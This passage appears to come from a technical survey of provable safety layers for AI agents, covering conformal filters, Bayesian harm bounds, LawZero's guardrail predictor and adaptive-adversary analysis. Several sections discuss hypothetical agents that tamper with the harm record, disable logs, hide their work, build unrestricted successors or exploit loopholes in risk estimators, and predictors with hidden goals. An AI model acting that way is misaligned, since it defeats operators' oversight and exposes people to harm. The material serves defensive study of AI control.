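This proof uses only arithmetic on the record of hits and misses. It doesn't depend on what causes the misses, so it holds for an adaptive adversary and for an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the layer. However, the layer must observe every hit and miss, and it must be able to use a range that includes every possible value. For a safety layer, using that range usually means blocking every action, which protects people only if the fallback is safe.

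### What an average miss rate permits

Misses can still come all in a row. In the example above, suppose the forecasts are exactly right for the first 1,900 steps. The level climbs from 0.05 to 1, and the range shrinks to nothing. An adversary can then cause 106 consecutive misses before the level drops below 0. The miss rate over these 2,006 steps is 5.3%, which is close to the target. If the layer guards a robot, one collision during those misses may matter more than the 1,900 steps without a miss.

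*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) points out that the probability of a miss at a given moment can be far from the target even when the data are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Bounding this probability at each step requires an assumption about how fast conditions change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) gives such a bound for outcomes that arrive several steps late, and the bound loosens as conditions change more during the delay.

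The update also treats every miss alike. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) warns that a series of severe violations can drive a system off course faster than the range can widen. The paper's update weights each miss by its cost, so a serious miss widens the range more, and it controls the long-run average cost as well as the miss rate.

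### Outcomes that blocking hides

When a layer blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm, so errₜ is often unknown. If the layer skips the update, a range that is too wide doesn't narrow, and the layer may keep blocking harmless actions indefinitely. If it records a hit, the level rises and the layer becomes more permissive without evidence that it should.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a related gap in feedback, in which a search tool's user can confirm the right document only if the tool retrieved it. Their method assumes independent data, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the setting to adversarial data.

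*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes even less information. In one example, a monitor for a language model either handles a case itself or passes it to a human or a stronger model. The correct answer becomes known only for the cases it passes on. The algorithm passes on each of T cases with probability 1/T^(1/3). It uses each answer to work out how every possible threshold would have done on that case, and gives the answer extra weight to stand in for the cases that nobody checked.

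With ten candidate thresholds and a coverage setting of 95%, the proof guarantees expected coverage of about 91% over a million cases, with about 10,000 sent to review. Over 1,000 cases, the guarantee is only 55%, with 100 reviews. Both coverage figures count a reviewed case as a miss. The same approach could work for blocked actions if reviewers or a simulator can judge a random sample of them without executing it, since execution could cause the harm the layer is meant to prevent. However, the proof assumes an oblivious adversary, so it does not cover an agent that changes its proposals after seeing which ones pass.

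### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method of Gibbs and Candès to a safety layer with a learned value function. One neural network compresses camera images into a state y, and another estimates Q(y, u), the safety margin that action u leaves if the safest actions follow. V(y) is the highest Q available in state y. The fallback takes the action with the highest Q, but nobody has certified that the fallback is safe.

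An ordinary filter of this kind switches to the fallback when the Q of the agent's action is below a fixed threshold ε. Adaptive Conformal Filtering adds a margin that depends on recent errors:

1. After each step, the layer uses the new state to calculate R, a revised figure for the Q of the action just executed.
2. It records the overestimate, max{Q − R, 0}. Underestimates count as zero because they do not endanger the system.
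3. It sets a margin q so that a share 1 − αₜ of past overestimates are no larger, and updates αₜ after each miss or hit.
4. It allows the agent's next action only if Q(y, u) > q + γε + (1 − γ) · l, where l is the current distance from failure and γ is a discount factor.

The experiments use γ = 0.98. With ε = 0.1 and l = 5, the last two terms add up to about 0.2. The agent's action then needs a Q above 0.7 if q is 0.5, or above 3.2 if large overestimates have raised q to 3. When αₜ falls low enough, q becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

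The theorem guarantees that, over a long run, overestimates exceed the margin q on at most a share α of steps, so the agent's actions lead to a state with V below ε on at most a share α of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee because it limits the average rate of violations but permits individual ones. It also applies to the learned V, which only approximates real safety. If the network misses a hazard both before and after an action, no error is recorded. Huriot and colleagues argue that the layer becomes more cautious as real safety declines, but this assumes that errors in V track changes in real safety.

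The share is also measured over all steps, including those the fallback controls. If the fallback is in control 80% of the time and α is 0.2, all of the agent's actions could lead to violations without exceeding the limit. The paper also states the same rate for the agent's own steps, which does not follow from the theorem.

The method avoids missing outcomes by scoring whichever action the layer executes. But while the fallback is in control, it scores the fallback's actions. Accurate estimates for the fallback's cautious driving can then reduce the margin that the layer applies to the agent.

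The first experiment used a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The networks had learned from a car with constant speed and exact steering, and some tests added random disturbances to the speed, the steering, or both. The table shows the number of steps, out of about 600 per run, on which V was at most 0.1, averaged over 16 runs. The target α was 0.2.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
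|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Every car reached all its goals. The adaptive filter used the fallback for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed filter. The theorem does not explain the improvement, because a target of 0.2 permits about 120 violations in 600 steps and even the unfiltered car had at most 20.

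Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tests, was harder. The car had to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps among fixed and movable obstacles. The results are averages over 25 runs.

| Filter | Steps with V below 0 | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
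| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter reduced violations to between a seventh and two-fifths of the fixed filter's number, with about the same use of the fallback. But with either filter, the car reached roughly four-fifths fewer goals. Both experiments also count low values of the learned V as violations, rather than collisions, so the network that controls the switching is also used to measure success.

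### Controlling the loss directly

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without prediction ranges. Their controller has a boldness setting bₜ and observes the loss from each action it takes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + s · (target loss − loss at step t)

A high loss makes the controller more cautious, and a low one makes it bolder. Since the rule uses only the loss from the executed action, it needs no information about blocked ones. It can also distinguish a near miss from a serious accident, which a count of misses cannot do. The average loss after t steps is at most

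target + ((b₁ − b_safe)/s + K) / t

for any sequence of events. With a target of 0.05, b₁ − b_safe = 1, s = 0.01 and K = 10, the limit after 10,000 steps is 0.061.

The fallback is defined by two numbers, b_safe and K: whenever boldness stays at or below b_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be no higher than the target, whatever happens. Lekeufack and colleagues allow K steps because even the most cautious robot may need time to change course. They acknowledge that such values may not exist, and that showing they do requires knowledge of the particular system. They also do not guarantee that the controller achieves anything useful while it keeps losses low.

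In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a recorded scene of pedestrians using either the controller or adaptive conformal inference. The controller was set to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. At three of four step sizes, the robot using it avoided collisions and crossed in 16 to 17 seconds. At the smallest step size, the controller adapted too slowly and the robot hit someone. With adaptive conformal inference, the robot took 25 to 27 seconds and had a collision at every step size tested. This method widened its prediction ranges after errors about distant pedestrians who were not in the robot's way. When the ranges left no path, the robot stood still, and people sometimes walked into it.

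A planner that ignored pedestrians altogether also collided, although its average distance from the nearest person was 4.1 metres, twice the required average.

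## A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

Conformal methods limit a layer's average error over a long run, but when harm is irreversible, an operator needs a limit on the probability of harm before each action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves such a limit for a layer that keeps a weighted set of theories about the world. The layer rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory assigns that action too high a probability of harm.

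### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk of a proposed action at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so a layer that averages the estimates and blocks actions above 10% would allow it. If the tenth member is right, the true risk is 60%. A layer that uses the highest estimate cannot underestimate the risk, because one of the ten estimates is correct.

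In practice some theories are more plausible than others. In Bayesian statistics each theory starts with a weight, called its prior, and every observation changes that weight:

new weight = old weight · probability that the theory gave to the observation, rescaled so that all weights add up to 1

The updated weights are the posterior. If two theories start with weights of 50% each, and one gave 80% probability to what then happened while the other gave it 20%, their weights become 80% and 20%.

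Each theory covers both how the world responds to an action and how likely harm is. The developer must therefore supply data that contain information about harm, but does not have to write down a definition of it. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work.

### Independent observations

The first result assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the set of theories is countable, no two theories are identical, and the true theory has a prior above zero, then its weight approaches 1 as data accumulate. From some point on, it has the largest weight. The safety layer multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, and uses the theory with the highest product.

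Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and give probabilities of harm of 2%, 10% and 20%. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 1.2%, 3% and 2%. The second product is the largest, so the layer uses the second theory's estimate of 10%. Once the true theory has the largest weight, the layer's estimate cannot be too low. The chosen theory has at least as high a product as the true one but no more weight, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. Before then, the estimate can be too low. In this example, if the third theory is true, the layer's estimate is half the real risk.

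The theorem does not give the amount of data required, which depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. If an event has a true probability of 60% and a rival theory puts it at 50%, it typically takes about 340 observations for the odds favoring the true theory over its rival to grow by a factor of 1,000. The theorem also assumes independent observations, which is unrealistic for a safety layer, as is the exchangeability that conformal prediction assumes.

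### Data shaped by the agent's policy

The second result drops independence. A theory now gives a probability for each observation in light of everything that came before, including the agent's actions. The true theory's weight need not approach 1, since a rival may make the same predictions forever. But it is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. For any δ between 0 and 1,

P(the true theory's weight ever falls below δ · its prior) ≤ δ

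With a prior of 1% and δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the weight never drops below 0.1%.

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's weight. Suppose the true theory and one rival have equal weights, so W = 2. The true theory gives the next event a probability of 50%, and the rival gives it 90%. If the event happens, the true theory's weight falls to 35.7% and W rises to 2.8. If it does not happen, the weight rises to 83.3% and W falls to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of W is still 2.

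In general, an observation z multiplies W by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and m(z) is the weighted average of its probabilities under all the theories. To find the expected value of this factor, we multiply it by p(z) and sum over all possible observations. The p(z) cancels, leaving the sum of m(z), which cannot exceed 1. W therefore never rises in expectation, so it is a supermartingale.

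Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold, an investor could expect a profit by buying now and selling if it did. So the chance is at most 10%. A tenfold rise in W means the true theory's weight has fallen to a tenth of its prior. This argument is known mathematically as Ville's inequality, from 1939.

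The argument still holds when an agent keeps changing its policy, and so changes which observations arrive, because each theory predicts observations given the latest action. The limit is also essentially the best possible. Suppose the first observation has a probability of 10% under the true theory and 100% under a rival, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory's prior is small, there is a 10% chance that its weight drops to about a tenth of the prior and never recovers.

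### From weights to a limit on harm

To use this result, the layer ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The final bound is:

if α < δ · (prior of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

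The bound holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight always stays above α. The combined weight never exceeds 1, so in that case the layer always keeps the true theory, and the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps is at least the true probability. The following example shows how much the bound depends on α.

| Theory | Weight | Share of combined weight so far | Probability of harm |
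|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 4% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

With α = 0.1, the layer keeps theories A and B and puts the risk at 4%. It puts the risk at 30% with α = 0.05 and at 90% with α = 0.01. The weighted average of the risk across all four theories is 6%, so at α = 0.1 the layer is less cautious than if it used that average.

The bound covers every action at once, so if the weights are exact, an agent cannot defeat it by searching for an action whose risk the layer underestimates.

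### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game with ten actions, or arms. Each arm has a random selection from ten features, which the agent can see, but a hidden list determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each payout also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but a payout above a threshold causes an explosion and ends it. The agent favours arms that it expects to pay well, so the game imitates a conflict between profit and safety. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so the layer can calculate the weights exactly.

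The layer rejected any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeded a limit C, and the episode ended if it rejected all ten. The researchers compared four estimates over 10,000 episodes:

- the figure from the theory with the highest product, although the data were not independent;
- the highest figure among the theories kept at a given α;
- the weighted average over all theories;
- the true probability, which a real layer could not know.

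With α near 0, the second method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions. The highest-product method was about as restrictive as the second method with a small α.

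The theorem applies only when α is small, which makes the layer restrictive. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. At the first step even the lowest-ranked theory has 1/1,024 of the combined weight, so the layer keeps all of them. It then evaluates each arm using the theory in which all of that arm's features count. The explosion threshold, calculated from the rules of the game, is about 4.1, so an arm with three features could have a 13% chance of exploding. If C is 10%, only arms with two features or fewer pass, which is about one arm in 18. In more than half of episodes no arm passes, and the game ends before the agent acts.

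A larger α makes the layer more useful but weakens its guarantee. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is at least as high as the true risk with probability 1 − α/prior, which reaches zero at α = 1/1,024. In a separate test with random actions and no rejections, the estimates were high enough much more often than this, but that was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

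### Why a limit on each step is not enough

When C was 10%, explosions were common even with the true probabilities, because the risks of separate steps compound. At 10% per step, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Keeping this chance below 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per step. The bound can also fail, with probability at most δ, so if δ is 10%, the overall limit on harm is about 20%. The operator adds δ only once, because the bound covers all steps together.

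*G-CARB* (2026) proves a similar result for harm per executed action. Suppose an agent takes ten actions per episode and the last one is harmful in half of all episodes. The rate of harm never exceeds one in ten actions, but half of the episodes end in harm.

### The truth among the theories, with exact weights

The proof requires the set of theories to include the true one. If it doesn't, the weights may never settle. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, but the only two theories put it at 70% and 30%. The weight of each theory then swings between almost 0 and almost 1 forever.

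*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique, argues that the guarantee does not hold if the true theory is missing from the set considered, and that checking whether it is present is as hard as the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but lowers the prior of each. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 0.1, α must be below one ten-millionth, so the layer is likely to be even more restrictive than in the bandit game.

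The weights must also be exact. They can be computed exactly for 1,024 theories but not for an agent in the real world, and Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks. Finding the most cautious theory among those kept is harder still, and a full theory of the agent's surroundings may be too large to work with. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's authors agreed that obtaining the oracle is the hard part and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

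Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power brings the approximation closer to the exact posterior without new data, so such a layer could become safer as AI systems become more powerful. However, no actual network reaches the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues list the remaining error as an open problem, and ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The exact bound holds even if an agent searches for underestimated risks, but an approximate version might not.

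### Corruption of the harm record

The layer learns about harm from a record that the agent may be able to alter. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and the other about when the record shows harm. While the record is accurate, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the agent causes harm and deletes the entry from the record, the data fit the second theory better, and the first theory loses weight even though it is true. Further data from the faulty record will tend to reduce its weight more.

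They reply that if α is small enough, both theories will very probably stay in the set until the record first fails. Suppose the agent proposes to disable the log. If tampering is a harm under the true theory, the risk might be 95% under that theory and zero under the other. The layer uses the higher figure and rejects the action, so it can prevent the first act of tampering.

This reply doesn't cover errors in the record that the agent didn't cause, such as those from a broken sensor or a reviewer mislabeling an incident. With such errors, the data no longer come from the true theory, so the proof no longer applies.

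### A mentor as the fallback

Some theories fit any amount of data and still assign harmless actions a high probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting the resulting overcaution with a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops a method that falls back on a mentor.

Actual rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. The prior covers every computable environment, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions. Some of these environments behave normally until a particular event E happens and then give a reward of −L forever. Past experience cannot rule them out if E has never happened. If they have a combined weight of p when an action would cause E, the agent's expected average reward after that action is at most

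1 − (L + 1) · p

The mentor takes over whenever the best expected reward is −1 or less. With L = 2,000 and p = 0.001, the limit is −1.001, so the agent either chooses a different action or hands over control. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for large enough L, the agent is never the first to cause any event with a sufficiently short description. Each extra bit of description halves p, so covering events that take ten more bits to describe requires an L about 1,000 times larger.

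Unlike the 2024 bound, this safety proof depends only on the breadth of the prior and does not require the true environment to be among the theories, though the performance guarantee does. The agent also hands over to a mentor at random, less and less often, to learn what works. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it does about as well as the best mentor on all but T^(2/3) of the first T steps, or all but 10,000 of the first million.

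No computer can run the method exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation. The agent also gives up beneficial actions that no mentor has tried, because it cannot distinguish good new actions from bad ones. It might build a successor without these restrictions, and the mentor may be unable to stop it.

### LawZero's guardrail

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit with Bengio as its scientific director, is developing a predictor for guardrails. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the most cautious plausible theory with a single network that approximates the posterior, which in effect averages over theories. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability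 of harm. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2% but allow one that raised it from 50% to 60%.

The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a predictor with hidden goals, which might deliberately underestimate harm:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, of any group of predictors with similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The 2026 paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. In one example, harming many users of a mental-health chatbot takes 10,000 separate misjudgements. If each had an independent 1% probability, the probability of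 all of them would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem does not assume independence, and a network's errors may be far from independent, since one blind spot can affect thousands of similar questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

The theorem measures harm by the exact posterior instead of the true theory, so the truth doesn't have to be among the theories. But it doesn't limit real harm from a hazard that is missing from the posterior, and it doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. Risk can also still accumulate across answers. The 2026 paper treats a limit on the total as a separate assumption and suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

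LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes plans for the predictor to check other AI systems' actions and block harmful ones, and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that can be attached to existing models. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of the predictor as a guardrail.

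## Whether the bounds survive error that depends on the agent's behaviour

When a safety layer overrides an agent, the agent may behave differently afterwards, which may change the mistakes the predictor makes. A deterministic rule still keeps its cap on the competitive ratio, although the ratio can leave out harm caused by the layer's own actions. A randomised rule can lose its cap. The better guarantees for accurate predictions apply only if the predictor is accurate in the situations the agent reaches, which the predictor's training data may not cover.

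### Deterministic rules keep their cap

The robustness bound holds for every input and every prediction, so it doesn't matter why a prediction was wrong. Suppose an agent chose each event in response to the layer's earlier actions. If the same events and predictions were recorded and replayed to a deterministic layer one step at a time, it would take the same actions at the same cost. The theorem limits the cost on this fixed input, so it also limits the cost of the original run.

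In the running example, an agent that wants to waste the operator's money can stop misbehaving on the day the operator buys the verified replacement. This cannot push the ratio above the cap of 1 + 1/λ, because the proof covers every possible length of the danger. The bound for threshold switching between a prediction-follower and a fallback holds for the same reason, provided the layer can still calculate what each would have paid under the events that occurred.

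### Randomised rules can lose theirs

Guarantees for randomised rules usually assume an oblivious adversary, as Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rawitz (2008) do for rent-or-buy. But an agent can often see when the operator buys the replacement and react. The table shows the effect for B = 100, using the best randomised rule against an oblivious adversary.

| Rule | Danger fixed in advance at 100 days or more | Danger ends on the day of purchase |
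|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 100 | 199 / 100 = 1.99 | 199 / 100 = 1.99 |
| Buy on a random day | 157.7 / 100 = 1.58 | 157.7 / 58.7 = 2.69 |

The random rule's average cost is the same in both columns, but the average optimum falls to 58.7 when the agent reacts.

No randomized rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.99 against such an agent. Every fixed purchase day has a ratio of at least 1.99 when the danger ends that day, so averaging over several days cannot lower it. For large B, the best possible guarantee therefore rises from 1.58 to 2. In lecture slides, Ziegler uses the same early ending to prove the deterministic limit and notes that 1.58 applies only to oblivious adversaries.

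Ben-David and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a randomised algorithm has a ratio of c against an adaptive offline adversary, some deterministic algorithm also has a ratio of c. The adversary sees every past move, so if no deterministic rule can always keep the ratio at c or below, the adversary can push it above c whatever moves the algorithm makes, even if they are drawn at random.

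With a cache of 100 slots, no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 100, so by the theorem no randomised rule can do so against an adaptive offline adversary. The robustness figures of 12.4 for Guard and 20.7 for Predictive Marker therefore hold only if requests do not react to what the cache has dropped. Deterministic threshold switching keeps its cap even if requests do react, but that cap is much higher, at 900. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020) proved in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* that the theorem need not hold in a distributed setting, where several components make decisions separately.

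### When an action raises later costs

The ratio itself can be misleading when the layer's actions affect later costs. Suppose a layer first chooses between two free actions. After one, each of the next 100 steps costs 1, whatever the layer does. After the other, each costs 100, perhaps because the agent has started to hide its work and every review takes longer.

A layer that chooses the second action incurs a total cost of 10,000. Competitive analysis takes the later costs as given, so OPT on the events that followed is also 10,000 and the ratio is 1. The theorem still holds, even though the other action would have led to a total cost of 100.

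Regret has the same problem in its usual form. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a replacement called policy regret. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss at step t after the actions x₁ to xₜ, and let X₁, X₂, … be the actions the layer takes. The two measures are

ordinary regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

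policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret compares each action with an alternative y, taking the layer's actual history as given. Policy regret compares the layer's actual result with the result it would have had if it had chosen y from the start. In the example, ordinary regret is zero and policy regret is 9,900. A layer could keep its ordinary regret low by provoking the agent into behaviour that makes every option equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

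No rule can keep policy regret low in every such situation. Suppose the layer does not know which of the two actions is harmful. Any rule chooses one of them first with probability at least 1/2. If that action is the harmful one, the expected loss is at least 5,050 (half of 10,000 plus half of 100), which is 50.5 times the minimum of 100. A forecast does not improve this worst case, because it may be wrong. Arora and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for any rule, some adaptive adversary makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of steps.

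They also show that low policy regret is possible if the adversary has a limited memory, so that each loss depends only on the current action and the m before it. Their method takes any algorithm with low ordinary regret and makes it repeat each action for a batch of b steps, with b larger than m. At the end of the batch, the algorithm receives the average loss. Earlier actions can affect at most the first m steps of each batch, which adds at most m per batch if losses lie between 0 and 1. If R(J) is the original algorithm's regret after J steps, then

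policy regret ≤ b · R(T/b) + T · m/b + b

For two actions, a standard algorithm has R(J) of about 3.1 · √J. With m = 10, batches of 400 steps and a million steps in total, the bound is about 88,000, or less than 0.09 per step. Short batches would give the effects of earlier actions too much weight, and long ones would leave the algorithm too few chances to learn. An action that permanently changes the agent violates both the memory limit and PROP's requirement that the fallback recover from disturbances.

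Other people's reactions can also make an accurate forecast useless. Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan (2025), in *On multiagent online problems with predictions*, study a version of rent-or-buy in which several users can share the price of a group licence. Each day every user may pledge part of the price B, and if the pledges reach B, everyone can use the licence from then on. If the others may pledge anything, the best ratio a deterministic rule can guarantee a single user is B + 1, even with a perfect forecast of how long that user will need the licence. A single buyer with a perfect forecast and a fixed price would have a ratio of 1.

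### Chained components

The same problem arises when one component's output becomes another's input. In an AI system, one model might summarise an agent's plan, a second might estimate the risk from the summary, and a safety layer might act on the estimate. Zhao and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a bound on such a chain. For each link i, let dᵢ be a limit on how much the component's output can multiply the next component's optimal cost. If the chain has m components, its cost is that of the last one, and the last one has robustness r, then

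expected cost ≤ r · d₁ · d₂ · … · dₘ₋₁ · OPT of the original problem

If we treat the first choice in the example above as one component and the 100 later steps as another, the later component has r = 1. But the first choice can raise the optimum from 100 to 10,000, so d₁ = 100 and the bound is 100 times the original optimum.

A component's consistency and robustness do not determine its distortion factor d, so developers must study the links between components as well as the components themselves. The last component needs either random numbers that are independent of everything earlier or a guarantee that holds for adaptive inputs. Otherwise, an earlier component's output could depend on the last component's random choices.

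Errors can also accumulate along a chain of components. Suppose each component doubles the error it receives and adds an error of 1. The error is 1 after the first component, 3 after the second and 1,023 after the tenth. Zhao and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for cases where small changes in one component's output cause limited changes in the next component's input. Without such a limit, the argument does not bound the final error.

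### Average error and largest error

The robustness bound holds whatever the prediction error is, but the consistency and smoothness bounds depend on that error. Developers often measure the average error on logged data. A safety layer that changes the agent's behaviour may lead the agent into situations that are rare in the logs, so the measured average may not match the error once the layer is in use.

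Suppose a predictor is wrong in 1% of logged cases, and one kind of situation makes up 1% of the log. The predictor could be wrong every time in that situation and right everywhere else. If the agent spends half its time in that situation, the error rate rises to 50% although the predictor has not changed. In general, if the agent encounters each situation at most β times as often as it appears in the log, its average error is at most β times the logged average. If the agent encounters situations that are absent from the log, the logged average does not limit its error there.

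A bound on the predictor's largest error over all states and actions still holds when the error depends on the agent's behaviour, because it applies wherever the agent goes. PROP's consistency theorem measures error this way. But a finite sample can't directly show how large the error is in situations it doesn't include. Adding up the errors along the agent's actual path is less demanding, but the total depends on the path, which depends on the layer's decisions.

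### How mistakes compound

In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's actions, and its own actions change the situations it later faces. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, because of this, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the length of the run.

Let a run have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Suppose that along the expert's runs, the learner would choose a different action at step t with probability εₜ, and that the average of these probabilities is ε. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that, in the worst case, it pays an extra 1 at every remaining step. This gives

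extra cost ≤ ε₁ · T + ε₂ · (T − 1) + … + ε_T · 1 ≤ εT²

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most 0.1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a simple example of this quadratic growth, taken from work by Kääriäinen. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and errs 0.1% of the time when the previous item is correct. When it has to use its own predictions, one error makes the following predictions wrong until another error happens to reverse it. Over 100 steps, the paper's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong predictions, compared with 0.1 if the model always received the correct previous item.

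This affects smoothness bounds such as OPT + 4η for metrical task systems. Suppose each wrong recommendation is a distance of 1 from the optimal state. A developer who tests the predictor on the expert's runs would expect η = 0.1 over 100 steps, and an extra cost of at most 0.4. If mistakes compound as badly as the theorem allows, η is 10 and the limit on the extra cost is 40. The smoothness bound holds in both cases, but the developer calculated it with the error from the expert's runs instead of the error from the agent's own runs.

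### Training on the states the learner reaches

The bound improves if ε measures the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove that

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + u · ε · T

The proof compares a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert then takes over. Increasing t by one changes a single decision, so the expected cost rises by at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step. Adding up the T differences gives the bound.

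With T = 100, ε = 0.1% and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 0.3. But if the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound 10 again. For a safety layer that imitates its fallback when the fallback is not in control, u depends on how well the fallback can recover from one bad action.

The DAgger algorithm from the same paper reduces the learner's error in its own situations:

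1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded actions.
2. The learner performs the task while the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken.
3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains the learner.
4. The last two steps repeat, and the developer keeps the version that does best on a separate test.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u · T, at least one version of the learned policy has an extra cost of at most u · ε · T plus a constant. The term ε is the average error of the best single policy on the situations collected in all the rounds, so it stays high if no available policy can imitate the expert well in those situations. The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round and a suitable loss function, though a related version covers finite data. The method also lets an imperfect learner act during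 training, which may be acceptable in a simulator, but an operator could hardly let an agent delete a real database to learn how it behaves afterwards.

### Better and worse cases

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a learner can sometimes avoid quadratic growth without practising. It studies learners that train only on an expert's recorded runs using log loss, a penalty of −ln(p) when the learner gave probability p to the expert's action. The penalties over a run add up to −ln of the probability of the whole run, so training reduces the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run, not just the average mistake rate per step.

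For a deterministic expert, let N be the number of candidate policies and n the number of recorded runs. Ignoring constants, the older bound on the extra cost was T² · ln(N)/n, and the new one is T · ln(N)/n. With T = 100, ln(N) = 10 and n = 10,000, the older bound is 10 and the new one is 0.1. If the total cost of a run has a fixed limit, the new bound does not grow with T. The new bound does not contradict the tight bound of εT², because the new analysis proves a smaller error rate.

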